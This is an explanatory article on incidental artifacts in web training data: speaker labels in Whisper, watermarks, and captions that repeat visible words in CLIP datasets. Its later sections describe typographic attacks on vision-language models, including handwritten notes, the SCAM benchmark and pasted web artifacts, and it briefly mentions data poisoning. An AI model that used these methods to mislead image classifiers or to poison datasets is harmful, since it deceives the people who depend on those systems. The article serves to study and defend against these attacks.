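# Incidental Text, Watermarks and Metadata in Web Training Data

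## What incidental artifacts are and how they enter web training data

Early versions of Whisper, a speech recognition system that OpenAI released in 2022, tended to add speakers' names to transcripts, and the names were plausible but almost always wrong. The model learned to do this because many of the transcripts OpenAI had gathered from the internet named the speaker, although thirty seconds of audio rarely reveals who is talking. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) reports that brief further training on transcripts without speaker labels removed the behavior.

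A speaker label of this kind is an artifact, meaning a mark in a training example that comes from how the item was made, published or collected, and is not part of the content the developers want the model to learn. Other examples are the watermark across a stock photo, the cookie notice on a web page, the camera settings stored in an image file and the line crediting whoever wrote the subtitles. A provenance artifact is one that shows where an item came from, such as a watermark or a web address.

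Artifacts matter mostly because they can become shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training data but not dependably elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on its scans, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease. The token is an artifact, but a shortcut can also be a real part of the scene, such as grass, which predicts cows because it appears in most photographs of them.

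*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from the Technical University of Darmstadt, formalizes the distinction. It defines a correlation between the answer and an input feature as spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Some of these correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from sampling, as in the survey's example of a dataset where only the waterbird photos bear a photographer's signature. Most artifacts are of this second kind. Collecting more data does not reliably help, since Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large and varied datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

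### From a web page to plain text

Most open datasets of web text start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the web since 2008. *FLUX* (2026) describes the archive's three formats. WARC files hold the raw server response, including the page's HTML, WET files hold plain text that Common Crawl has extracted, and WAT files hold structured metadata.

A dataset builder can use the WET text directly or run separate extraction software on the WARC files to remove more boilerplate (text repeated across many pages, such as menus, cookie notices and licence headers). The extractors use rough rules. For example, jusText splits the page into blocks and evaluates each by its length, link density and share of common function words (Li, Gardner and colleagues, *Beyond a Single Extractor*, 2026). Separate extraction seems to improve the models trained on the text. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction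 and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), models trained on WET text averaged 40.6% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 44% to 45% for models trained on text from any of three dedicated extractors.

This step removes page layout and most menus, headers, footers and advertisements. Some builders remove more. The pipeline in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) also deletes every web address from the running text and drops lines that hold only navigation buttons or social-media counters. Artifacts remain when the rules misclassify them as prose or deliberately keep them. The extractor trafilatura, for example, keeps comments, which presumably include some usernames and sign-offs.

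How much text survives extraction depends heavily on the tool. From the same 10,000 WARC files, *FLUX* obtained 279 billion tokens (the words and word pieces that language models read) with the extractor Resiliparse and 137 billion with trafilatura. Li and colleagues ran three extractors through the same filtering pipeline and found that, of the pages that passed with at least one extractor, 61% passed with only one.

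Strict removal can also discard useful content. jusText generally drops tables because its rules classify them as clutter. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mix that included pages with tables. On a test of questions about tables, the model trained on pages processed with Resiliparse scored 11.9, and the jusText model scored 1.6.

Pipelines also add artifacts. Trafilatura tries to rewrite tables in markdown, a plain-text notation that the page's author never used. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) anonymized email and public IP addresses before release, so the text at those points comes from the pipeline.

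A page's URL is usually kept, but stored separately from the text. *Infini-News* (2026), a processed archive of 1.3 billion news articles, stores each article's title, date and source URL in separate fields. A language model is trained on these fields only if a developer adds them back into the document, which some do deliberately.

### From an image link to a captioned picture

Image datasets use the same archive differently. The code that embeds a picture in a web page contains the picture's address and often an alt text, a description that screen readers speak aloud for blind visitors and that search engines index. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) collected these pairs of addresses and descriptions from the WAT files and treated each alt text as a caption.

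Many alt texts are poor captions. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) points out that a large share of websites do not follow the accessibility guidelines for writing alt text, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists boilerplate and spam among the usual contents of raw image-text pairs. Captions from photo-sharing sites have similar problems. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) found automatic file names used as titles and camera exposure settings used as descriptions in a collection of 100 million Flickr images. When they kept only the images with titles or descriptions in natural English, 15 million remained.

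*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the extraction keeps the image's URL but not the URL of the page where it appeared. A credit line or licence printed beneath the image is therefore lost unless the alt text repeats it. Everything in the image itself stays, including logos, words on signs, and watermarks, which Lee and colleagues estimate are on roughly one image in ten.

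The next step is to download the images. For CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (*DataComp*, 2023) found about 88 billion candidate pairs, tried to download about 40 billion and obtained 16.8 billion. The published dataset is a table of links and captions, so each later user has to download the images again, and site owners may have replaced or deleted some of them by then. CommonPool includes a digital fingerprint of every image so that users can detect replacements.

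Downloading also changes the pictures. The standard tool, img2dataset, by default shrinks each one to 256 by 256 pixels and pads it with white borders. CommonPool's settings cap the longer side at 512 pixels and blur every face that a detector finds. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that the detector misses at least 100 million images of real faces, so the blur is itself an artifact that appears on only some faces.

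Image files also carry EXIF data, a standard block of metadata about the picture and the device that took it. The download tool saves this data separately from the image, so it is left out when a model trains on pixels and captions. In a sample of 4.8 million English-captioned images, Lee and colleagues found that 2.3% had a filled-in copyright field in their EXIF data, 0.2% had a copyright notice in the caption, and fewer still had one visible in the picture.

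In the last step, LAION's builders used an existing CLIP model (explained below) to score how well each caption matched its picture, and they dropped English pairs scoring under 0.28. This threshold and a slightly lower one for other languages removed around 90% of 50 billion pairs. The score measures any kind of match between caption and picture, so a picture of a slogan captioned with that slogan can pass easily. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) examines how such pairs affect models.

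### From a recording to a transcript

For Whisper, OpenAI gathered 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts online. Its software checked that the spoken and written languages matched, removed near-duplicate transcripts, and cut the audio into 30-second segments, each paired with the transcript text from that segment.

Much of the filtering targeted one artifact, the traces of older speech recognition software. Many online transcripts are machine output, recognizable by text that is all in capitals or has no commas. OpenAI never released the data, but Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoASR*, built an open counterpart and measured how such traces affected accuracy. Their smallest model, trained on about 2 million hours with no quality filter, got 37.2% of words wrong on average across 14 tests of short recordings. Dropping transcripts in which a line repeats the one before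 it, another sign of machine output, removed about 40% of the data and lowered the error rate to 22.7%.

Text that people wrote into the subtitles is harder to catch. The film dataset *REFRAMED* (2026) took its subtitles from a public download site, and its makers reviewed by hand the segments that contained web addresses or other attributions. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) notes that subtitlers also shorten what people say and adjust tenses. Searching for suspicious strings will not find these changes.

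Splitting audio and subtitles by timestamp creates a further problem. If a subtitler's credit is on screen during the closing music, the credit becomes the "correct" transcript of that music. This is probably related to the sign-offs that Whisper writes over audio without speech, such as the "thank you for watching" reported in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), though nobody outside OpenAI can check the training files.

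Whisper does not receive the video, and resampling all audio to 16,000 measurements a second removes any trace of the recording equipment above 8,000 hertz. The pipeline also adds markers for the language, the task, and the start and end time of each caption.

### Two training objectives

What a model does with a surviving mark depends on what its training rewards. Two objectives cover most of the systems that matter here.

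CLIP, the method that Radford and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a model to match images with captions. A vision encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into numbers that the rest can use, converts each picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. Training takes a batch of N pairs and compares every picture with every caption. Write s(i, j) for the similarity of picture i and caption j (the cosine of the angle between their two lists, times a learned scaling factor). For picture i, the model's probability of choosing the right caption is

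exp s(i, i) / [exp s(i, 1) + exp s(i, 2) + … + exp s(i, N)]

and training raises this probability, along with the matching one for choosing the right picture given a caption. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. Nothing in the objective requires the model to recognize the subject of a photo. If a caption contains the name of a picture agency and only one picture in the batch has that agency's watermark, reading the watermark is enough.

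A language model predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training minimizes the sum of −log P(next token | all earlier tokens) over the whole document. Every token normally counts equally, so the model is trained to predict a cookie notice just as it is trained to predict the article above it. The model can also lower this sum by using anything early in the document that helps predict what follows, including a web address or a username. Whisper's text decoder works the same way, but also uses the audio to predict each token.

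A large vision-language model connects a vision encoder, often one trained with CLIP's method, to a language model so that it can answer questions about images. The combined model may retain patterns that the encoder learned from web captions.

### Why a rare mark can be strong evidence

Take an invented example. A photographer's tag appears on 20% of the horse photos in a dataset and on 0.1% of all the other photos. Bayes' rule gives the effect of seeing the tag:

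P(horse | tag) / P(other | tag) = [P(horse) / P(other)] × [P(tag | horse) / P(tag | other)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, here 0.20 / 0.001 = 200, so the tag multiplies the odds of "horse" by 200. If 1% of the photos show horses, the tag alone raises the odds from 1:99 to about 2:1, and the probability from 1% to 67%.

Only about 3 photos in 1,000 bear this tag, so someone browsing the dataset could easily miss it. A missing tag changes the odds little, multiplying them by only 0.8. An ordinary test would not expose the problem either, because test photos from the same collection have the same tags, and the tag improves the model's score on them. The ratio may be 1 for photos from anywhere else, in which case the model's confidence is baseless.

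A trained network does not calculate this ratio, which shows only what the data would justify. *Navigating Shortcuts* reports that models tend to rely on a shortcut when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the intended features. A crisp tag that always appears in the same corner meets both conditions, and image classifiers have relied on photographers' tags.

### What a model does with a mark

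The pneumonia classifier used a mark as evidence about the content. A model that generates text, images or sound can also reproduce the mark, as Whisper did when it supplied speakers' names. The mark can also change the model's behavior when it appears in the input. For example, a language model that has seen a certain web address above thousands of legal documents may answer in legal language when a user pastes that address into a question. These effects overlap because they all come from the same learned associations, but their harms differ. Relying on a misleading mark produces a false answer, reproducing a mark puts unwanted material into the output, and a change in behavior may go unnoticed until someone happens to enter the mark that causes it.

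Most of these cues, such as the metal tokens on X-rays, arise by accident. An attacker can also plant a cue by adding doctored examples to the training data, which is known as data poisoning. Datasets published as lists of links are vulnerable to this because the image behind a link can change. Exploiting an accidental cue takes less effort. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) searched a public image collection for logos and scraps of text that models associated with some category, then pasted them onto unrelated images to change the models' answers. They did not alter the training data and needed only query access to the model.

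Whether a mark is a nuisance depends on the task. In the waterbirds example from *Navigating Shortcuts*, the water is the relevant feature for someone sorting birds by habitat, and the beak is the distraction. A watermark is noise for a horse detector but the relevant signal for an agency looking for stolen photos. Speaker names belong in the minutes of a meeting, but they were a problem for Whisper because it had no way to determine them. A web address can help a language model tell an encyclopedia from a shop, and the words on a street sign or medicine bottle are often the part of a picture that a user asks about.

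## How captions that repeat visible words teach image models to read

Radford and colleagues list text recognition among the abilities that CLIP acquired from its 400 million image-text pairs from the web, although OpenAI did not set out to build a reading system. Much of this ability probably comes from parrot captions, which repeat at least one word visible in the image. Reading here means only that the vision encoder gives a picture of a word a numerical representation close to the one that the text encoder gives the word itself.

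### Why matching rewards reading

CLIP's training raises the two matching probabilities described earlier, which amounts to lowering this loss for a batch of N pairs:

L = (1 / 2N) × Σᵢ [−log p(caption i | picture i) − log p(picture i | caption i)]

Take an invented batch of four pairs. Three are covers of novels, each showing a misty landscape, and their captions give only the title and author. The fourth is a photo of a dog on a beach. Suppose the vision encoder can recognize a book but cannot read. The first cover then has the same cosine similarity, say 0.25, to all three book captions, and 0.15 to the dog caption. OpenAI capped the scaling factor at 100, and multiplying by 100 gives 25, 25, 25 and 15. The model's probability for the right caption is

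e²⁵ / (e²⁵ + e²⁵ + e²⁵ + e¹⁵) ≈ 0.33

so this cover adds −log 0.33, or about 1.10, to the sum. Now let the encoder pick up the printed title, which raises the similarity to the right caption from 0.25 to 0.30 and changes nothing else. The probability becomes

e³⁰ / (e³⁰ + e²⁵ + e²⁵ + e¹⁵) ≈ 0.987

and the cover adds only 0.013. If the same numbers hold for the other two covers and in the caption-to-picture direction, and the dog is an easy match either way, L falls from 0.82 to 0.01. The landscapes contributed nothing to this.

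Reading helps even more in a real training batch. If 1% of the 32,768 pictures in an OpenAI batch were book covers, an encoder that recognized only "book" would have to guess among about 328 captions.

An encoder that can read the title also learns little else from the pair. The slope of −log p with respect to the correct similarity is p − 1. In the example, it shrinks from −0.67 to −0.013 once the encoder can read the title, so the training signal to improve this match becomes about 50 times weaker. Recognizing the landscape would still improve the match if the caption named it, but not if the caption only repeats the title.

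### How often captions repeat visible words

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Yiqi Lin and colleagues measured how common such pairs are in LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. They analyzed 1.99 billion of its 2.32 billion pairs using optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds and reads text in images, and found embedded text in 54.6% of the images.

They then computed an overlap rate for each pair:

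overlap rate = distinct caption words also found in the image / distinct caption words

One caption in the dataset is "Flute is my super power Tote Bag". The first five of its seven words (71%) are printed on the bag, and only the last two describe the object.

The average rate was 15.4% across the whole dataset and 28.2% among images with embedded text. OCR often misspells words, so Lin and colleagues also counted near matches, which raised the averages to 30.5% and 55.8%. The exact count is probably too low. *T-MARS* (2023), which proposes a filtering method, notes that even the best software misses some text in web images. The looser count may be too high, because short words can resemble each other by chance.

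About 664 million of the images had parrot captions, which is a third of the dataset and 61% of the images with embedded text. (The paper's introduction puts the second share at over 90%, but its table gives 61%.) A single shared word such as "the" is enough to make a parrot caption, so the overlap rate is more informative about the dataset than this figure. Most of the captions repeated only a few words, though many repeated nearly everything.

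When Lin's team grouped the images by appearance, every group contained some embedded text. The images with the highest CLIP scores, the scores for how well an image and caption match that were used to build LAION, were often posters, book covers, advertisements, television screenshots and presentation slides.

### Painting the words out

A poster could also score highly because of a clean design or an accurate caption. To isolate the effect of the embedded text, Lin and colleagues ran a counterfactual test. They removed only that text, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels, and used OpenAI's CLIP to score each image against its unchanged caption. The mean score fell from 0.336 to 0.297.

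Painting over the text in a picture also destroys other information. As a control, the researchers painted over random areas instead, using the text positions from other images, and the mean fell only to 0.326. So roughly three quarters of the drop came from losing the words.

Removing only the words that the caption repeats had almost the same effect as removing all the text. The mean CLIP score fell to 0.299, compared with 0.334 for this test's random control. The difference of 0.035 matters because CLIP scores in this dataset fall within a narrow range. Images with no text averaged 0.322, and the cutoff for entering the dataset was 0.28.

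Some images scored higher without their text. In one of the paper's examples, the name "EMILY" printed on a bag was unrelated to what the caption described and lowered the score.

### Training on parrot captions

The removal test shows that a finished model relies on visible words. To find out whether parrot captions produce this reliance, Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models from scratch on selected parts of LAION-2B. They tested the models on ImageNet, where a model has to choose among 1,000 category names for each photo and random guessing would score 0.1%. These are the results for one common type of vision encoder, ResNet-50:

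| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy, 3 million pairs | ImageNet accuracy, 12 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 20.4% | 36.0% |
| No image has embedded text | 22.8% | 40.9% |
| Every image has embedded text | 7.1% | 12.9% |
| Every image has embedded text, no caption repeats it | 19.3% | 34.9% |
| At least 30% of caption words are in the image | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| All caption words are in the image | 1.2% | 1.7% |

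The model in the fourth row was trained only on images that contain text, yet it does nearly as well as one trained on a random sample, so text in an image is mostly harmless when the caption is about something else. The model does much worse when the caption repeats the text. Quadrupling the data hardly helps, raising accuracy with full overlap only from 1.2% to 1.7%.

This fits the arithmetic of the book covers, but the comparison is less controlled than the removal test. The subsets contain different images, and a set of slides and slogans probably shows fewer of the animals and objects in ImageNet's categories. The captions with high overlap were also shorter on average. A better-controlled experiment would keep the images fixed and rewrite the captions.

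Training on captions that repeat visible words makes models better at reading, which partly offsets their losses on other visual tasks. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with BLIP, a model that can caption images and answer questions about them. On TextVQA, a set of questions that require reading text in photos, accuracy was 15.4% after training on a random sample and 19.6% after training on pairs with at least 50% overlap. On VQAv2, which mostly requires looking at the scene, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. When the model had to find a photo from its description, it ranked the right one first 35.9% of the time instead of 48.9%.

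Stricter selection eventually harmed both skills. Training on pairs whose CLIP scores fell by at least 0.3 when the text was removed gave a TextVQA accuracy of 18.4%, compared with 21.1% for a cutoff of 0.2. A developer who wants a model to read signs and labels therefore has a reason to keep some parrot captions but limit their share of the data.

### Reading without captions

Parrot captions are an efficient way to teach reading, but not the only one. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two encoders on the same 10 million images, one with CLIP's method and the other with DINO, which ignores captions and learns by comparing altered views of the same picture. The two were about equally accurate on ImageNet. When the team connected each encoder to a language model, the CLIP version answered 47.5% of questions about text in images correctly, compared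 with 40.0% for the DINO version. The two versions did almost equally well on questions about documents and charts.

Models trained without captions can catch up with captioned models on reading tests if enough of their training images contain text. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) used a web collection of 2 billion images, of which 50.3% contained text, close to LAION's share. A CLIP model trained on the whole collection scored 36.1 on a group of text and chart tests, and a DINO-style model of the same size scored 26.8. Training the DINO-style model only on images with text raised its score to 33.2, and training it only on the 1.3% of images that showed charts, tables or documents raised it to 40.4, above the CLIP model's score.

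These tests add a language model and train it further, which may account for some of the reading ability. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) tested encoders directly by printing words on photographs and checking which words received similar representations. In the two largest DINOv3 models, which were trained without captions, the capital was among the ten candidates nearest to the country's name, out of 1,560, for 60% of countries. The figure was 55% for a CLIP model and 2% or less for the older DINOv2 models. CLIP was ahead on synonyms, at 20% against 10% for the better DINOv3 model.

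*DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model is much worse than models trained on captions at connecting written characters with what they stand for. Captions seem to make reading easier to learn, so fairly small models can pick it up, while image-only training needs a very large model or a lot of text in the training data.

### How filtering passes the habit on

A CLIP model's preference for visible words matters more when developers use the model to choose training data. The OpenAI model that scored LAION's candidate pairs already had this preference. A poster might score 0.26 on its picture alone. If its caption repeats the slogan and this adds 0.035, roughly the average effect in the removal test, the pair would score 0.295 and pass the cutoff of 0.28. A photo with no text that also scores 0.26 would be excluded. Developers then train new CLIP models on the surviving pairs and can use those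 models to filter the next dataset.

Lin and colleagues found some direct evidence that such selection is counterproductive. They grouped image-caption pairs by how much the CLIP score fell when they removed the repeated words. The group with the largest falls, 0.3 or more, had the highest average score, 0.380, but a model trained on it reached only 0.5% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairs whose scores rose averaged 0.326, and a model trained on them reached 12.5%. At least among these groups, a higher CLIP score went with worse training data.

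Dataset builders still filter by CLIP score because it helps overall. A model trained on an unfiltered pool of 1.28 billion web pairs reached 45.9% on ImageNet. Gadre and colleagues applied LAION's filtering rules to the same pool, kept about 130 million pairs, and reached 55.3%. Filtering by score removes many captions that have nothing to do with their images, and this apparently outweighs the extra parrot captions.

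It is uncertain how much this tendency to read text grows with each round of the feedback loop. To test reading, Lin's team printed single words on blank backgrounds and used each model to measure how similar each image was to its word. OpenAI's CLIP averaged 0.317, and OpenCLIP, trained on LAION-2B, averaged 0.368. The feedback loop would produce a higher score for OpenCLIP, but OpenCLIP also had about five times as much data, and similarity values from different models are not strictly comparable.

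The same test shows that filtering cannot be the only cause. The model trained on the unfiltered pool of 1.28 billion pairs averaged 0.338, more than OpenAI's CLIP. OpenAI also had no earlier CLIP to filter its own dataset with. It searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 common words, phrases and names. Shops and publishers evidently write many captions that repeat visible words, and CLIP filtering presumably raises the share of such captions. The size of that increase can't be determined from the LAION-2B profile alone, because it does not cover the pairs that LAION rejected.

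The closest available comparison is Conceptual 12M (CC12M), a dataset whose builders selected web images by fixed rules, without CLIP scores. Lin and colleagues found embedded text in 37.1% of the 9.2 million CC12M images they profiled. The overlap rate was 6.2%, or 16.8% with near matches, roughly half LAION's rate or less.

Text-heavy pairs from CC12M also did less harm in training than those from LAION-2B. In sets of 3 million pairs, restricting training to images with text lowered ImageNet accuracy from 20.5% to 16.1% for CC12M and from 20.4% to 7.1% for LAION-2B. This difference is consistent with overlap between captions and visible text being the main problem, though the rules used to build CC12M may have improved its captions in other ways.

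In the removal test, painting out all text lowered the mean score in CC12M by only 0.011, but that average includes images that had no text to remove. Among the 37.1% of images with text, the average drop is about 0.03, not far from LAION's 0.038. The scoring model reacts to visible words in both datasets, but CC12M contains fewer of them.

### Machine-written captions

Many newer datasets replace the alt text with an image description written by a large vision-language model. Whether these captions repeat visible words depends heavily on the model's instructions. Some developers tell the model to include those words, while others tell it to leave them out.

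*ROVI* (2025), a dataset for generating images with objects in specified places, devotes about half of its captioning instructions to preventing transcription and speculation, because a word such as "RUBBISH" in the caption can lead an object detector to look for rubbish. But developers of image generators often want the transcription, because it helps their models draw legible text. According to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), the captioning system for Z-Image first lists all the text in a picture and then writes the description. The one for Qwen-Image puts the text and the presence of a watermark in their own fields, apart from the scene description.

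A captioner can also use both the image and its existing text. For *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024), researchers gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash each image with its alt text and page title. The model sometimes used words in the image to correct the alt text, so a new caption may repeat visible words that the alt text lacked.

The largest recent audit measures the accuracy of captions more than their overlap with visible text. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) released captions for about 490 million images and compared samples of them with captions from earlier datasets. Two separate models judged whether the image supported each claim in a caption. In the earlier datasets, they found no support for 30% to 35% of the claims about visible text, a higher rate than for any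 other kind of claim. In the new captions, one judge found no support for 6% of these claims and the other for 17%. The judges disagreed on about one text claim in eight, so these are rough estimates. A model trained on a wrong transcription gets no reward for reading correctly and may learn to associate the wrong words with the image.

Oh and colleagues told their captioner to describe the scene first and to append any large, legible text in a block at the end. Their audit does not include the overlap rate, which would probably be low because the captions run to well over 150 words. Training would still reward reading at a low rate, since one rare title can identify a picture even in a long caption. The position of the text may matter more. The original CLIP text encoder accepts only 77 tokens, and more than 99.8% of these captions are longer, so truncation would usually remove the text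 block before the model could learn from it.

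## Typographic attacks: written words that override what an image shows

A typographic attack exploits a model's ability to read by placing misleading words in an image or scene, so that the model reports the words instead of the object. In the best-known demonstration, researchers at OpenAI taped a paper label with the word "iPod" to a Granny Smith apple. CLIP identified the bare apple correctly but classified the labeled one as an iPod with near certainty.

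Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) published the demonstration in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, about two months after OpenAI announced CLIP. While studying individual units in CLIP's vision encoder, they found many that respond to one concept in several forms. One unit responds to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Multimodal neurons*, shows that adding dollar signs to a photo of a dog could make the model classify it as a piggy bank. Handwriting often worked too, so an attacker needed only pen and paper.

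To measure how often such attacks succeed, Goh and colleagues printed a word eight times over each of 1,000 ImageNet photos, changing about 7% to 8% of the pixels. Without the added text, a classifier built on CLIP's representations labeled 74.2% of the photos correctly. The word "trash" made it answer "waste container" for 95.4% of them, "shark" produced "great white shark" for 62.2%, and dollar signs produced "piggy bank" for 36.4%. The team had picked these words because they seemed effective, and other words change the classifier's answer much less often.

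### How a word changes the answer

When a CLIP model has to label a photo of a clock with a sticky note beside it as either "clock" or "taxi", it compares the whole picture, including the note, with each label and picks the label with the higher similarity. It makes this comparison the same way it compares pictures with captions in training. Each label is usually first inserted into a phrase such as "a photo of a clock".

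Suppose that the similarities are 0.26 for "clock" and 0.17 for "taxi" when the note is blank (these numbers are invented). With a scaling factor of 100, the probability of "clock" is e²⁶ / (e²⁶ + e¹⁷), or more than 99.9%. Now someone writes "taxi" on the note. Because the encoder can read, the picture's representation moves toward the label "taxi". If the similarities become 0.24 for "clock" and 0.26 for "taxi", the probability of "taxi" is

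e²⁶ / (e²⁴ + e²⁶) ≈ 0.88

The similarity to "clock" has fallen by only 0.02, so the picture's representation still contains plenty of evidence of a clock. The written word added more evidence for "taxi". The outcome also depends on the candidate labels. If "taxi" and similar words were not among them, "clock" would probably still rank first.

### The SCAM benchmark

The benchmark *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) contained the largest set of real-world attack photos up to then. Nine people with different smartphones photographed everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it. The 1,162 photos cover 660 kinds of object and 206 attack words, including traffic terms such as "no left turn".

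Each photo has two edited copies, which makes the benchmark a counterfactual test. In one, the researchers covered the handwriting with the note's own color. In the other, they replaced the handwriting with the same word in a standard digital font, keeping the original ink color. The CLIP-type models had to choose between the true object and the attack word. The large vision-language models got the same choice as a multiple-choice question, "What entity is depicted in the image?", and had to answer only (a) or (b).

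Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points with handwritten words and 36 points with digital ones. These are some of the individual results:

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L-14-336 | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| CLIP trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B-16 | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B-16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
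| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

OpenAI's CLIP scored 33.9%, where random guessing would score 50%, so it followed the note about twice as often as the object. All of OpenAI's original CLIP models did badly, whatever their size. SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different training loss, did better. Part of this advantage may come from its training data, but SigLIP models also did somewhat better than CLIP models when both were trained on the same dataset (75.8% against 69.0%, with only two models of each kind).

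The digital twins are useful because they are much easier to make than handwritten notes. For an average CLIP-type model, the two versions had the same outcome on about 85% of the photos, and where they differed, usually only the digital word worked. Tests that use only digital text may therefore overstate how vulnerable these models are to handwriting. The large vision-language models showed no consistent difference between the two versions.

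### Training data and the ability to read

The benchmark includes ten models that share one architecture, ViT-B-16, but were trained on different data. A model trained on an unfiltered part of CommonPool, the public collection of image-text pairs from the web described earlier, got 88.7% right under attack. When the training data was filtered by CLIP scores from OpenAI's model, accuracy was 71.2%. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that the filter appears to pass on the OpenAI model's own susceptibility to these attacks. This fits the earlier evidence that CLIP scores favor parrot captions.

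Filtering does not by itself lower the score. Models trained on pairs whose captions or images matched ImageNet's categories scored 91.8% and 91.0% respectively, slightly better than the unfiltered model. LAION's filtering rules, which also use CLIP scores, gave 79.2%.

A rival explanation is that the model trained on unfiltered data is simply weaker and resists because it reads less well. Poor reading certainly protects some models. SCAM's full results include CLIP-type models trained on CommonPool at four scales, and the smallest ones hardly react to the notes at all:

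| Training examples seen | Encoder | Unfiltered data, blank → attacked | CLIP-score filter, blank → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | ViT-B-32 | 74.7% → 74.3% | 76.3% → 76.6% |
| 128 million | ViT-B-32 | 88.1% → 89.8% | 91.3% → 90.7% |
| About 1 billion | ViT-B-16 | 98.0% → 88.7% | 98.5% → 71.2% |
| 13 billion | ViT-L-14 | 99.5% → 74.7% | 99.5% → 57.6% |

The models in the first two rows presumably resist the attack because they have not learned to read. A model that misses a quarter of the objects even without an attack is not a good example of robustness. Unfiltered data does not prevent the problem, since the loss with such data grows from zero to 9 and then 25 points as training gets longer and the encoder gets larger.

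Poor reading is a less convincing explanation for the gap between the two columns. At the largest scale, both models identified 99.5% of the objects beside blank notes, yet the filtered one lost 17 points more under attack. This does not prove that they are equally capable, since choosing between two unrelated labels is easy. A model trained on the same unfiltered pool also scored slightly higher than OpenAI's CLIP in the printed-word test described earlier, which gives no sign that it could not read.

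The two explanations overlap because the attack depends on the model's ability to read. Training on more parrot captions probably increases both that ability and the susceptibility. It is unclear whether a model can be good at both recognizing objects and reading without being misled by every note. One multilingual SigLIP model had encouraging results, identifying 99.4% of the objects with blank notes and 89.7% under attack, but SCAM did not measure how well the CLIP-type models read. Testing the same encoders for reading, object recognition and resistance to attack would help to settle this.

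### Note size, patch size and language models

Larger notes did more damage. Averaged over all 99 models, accuracy fell steadily as the note took up more of the picture.

The encoder's patch size seems to matter too. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts each picture into square patches, and the first number in the model's name, such as the 32 in ViT-B-32, gives their width in pixels. Among models trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B-32 scored 74.7% under attack and ViT-B-16 scored 69.2%. Three of the four models with 14-pixel patches scored 62% to 63%. Smaller patches may make small letters easier to read. However, the models with 14-pixel patches are also larger, and the biggest of them scored 70.9%. Across all the CLIP-type models, model size had no clear relationship with susceptibility.

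For large vision-language models, the size of the language model mattered more. The LLaVA 1.6 models all use OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336, the encoder that scored 33.9% on its own. They scored about 58% with 7 or 13 billion parameters and 84.9% with 34 billion. Google's Gemma 3 scored 58.1% with 4 billion parameters, 52.0% with 12 billion and 81.7% with 27 billion. Other things also changed with size, such as the largest LLaVA using a different family of language model from the 13-billion version. And the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored only 71.0%.

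The larger LLaVA models resisted these attacks better and also scored higher on tests of reading text in photos. A capable language model can apparently use words in an image when they answer the question and discount them when they do not. However, Westerhoff and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the opposite relationship between reading ability and resistance.

To test whether the encoder causes the problem, the team retrained LLaVA 1.5 with a more robust one, CLIPA, which on its own lost 25 points under attack, compared with 65 for the original encoder. They kept the language model, training data and training procedure the same. The new LLaVA scored 89.7% with blank notes and 45.5% under attack, both lower than the original's 97.2% and 54.7%. The attack lowered the two models' scores by about the same amount, 44 points for the new one and 42 for the original.

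This was a single small experiment with no tuning, so a better encoder might still solve the problem. The failure may have occurred because LLaVA passes the encoder's output for separate patches to the language model, while CLIP compares one summary of the whole picture with each label. An encoder whose summary is little affected by the note may still pass on the written word in its patch outputs.

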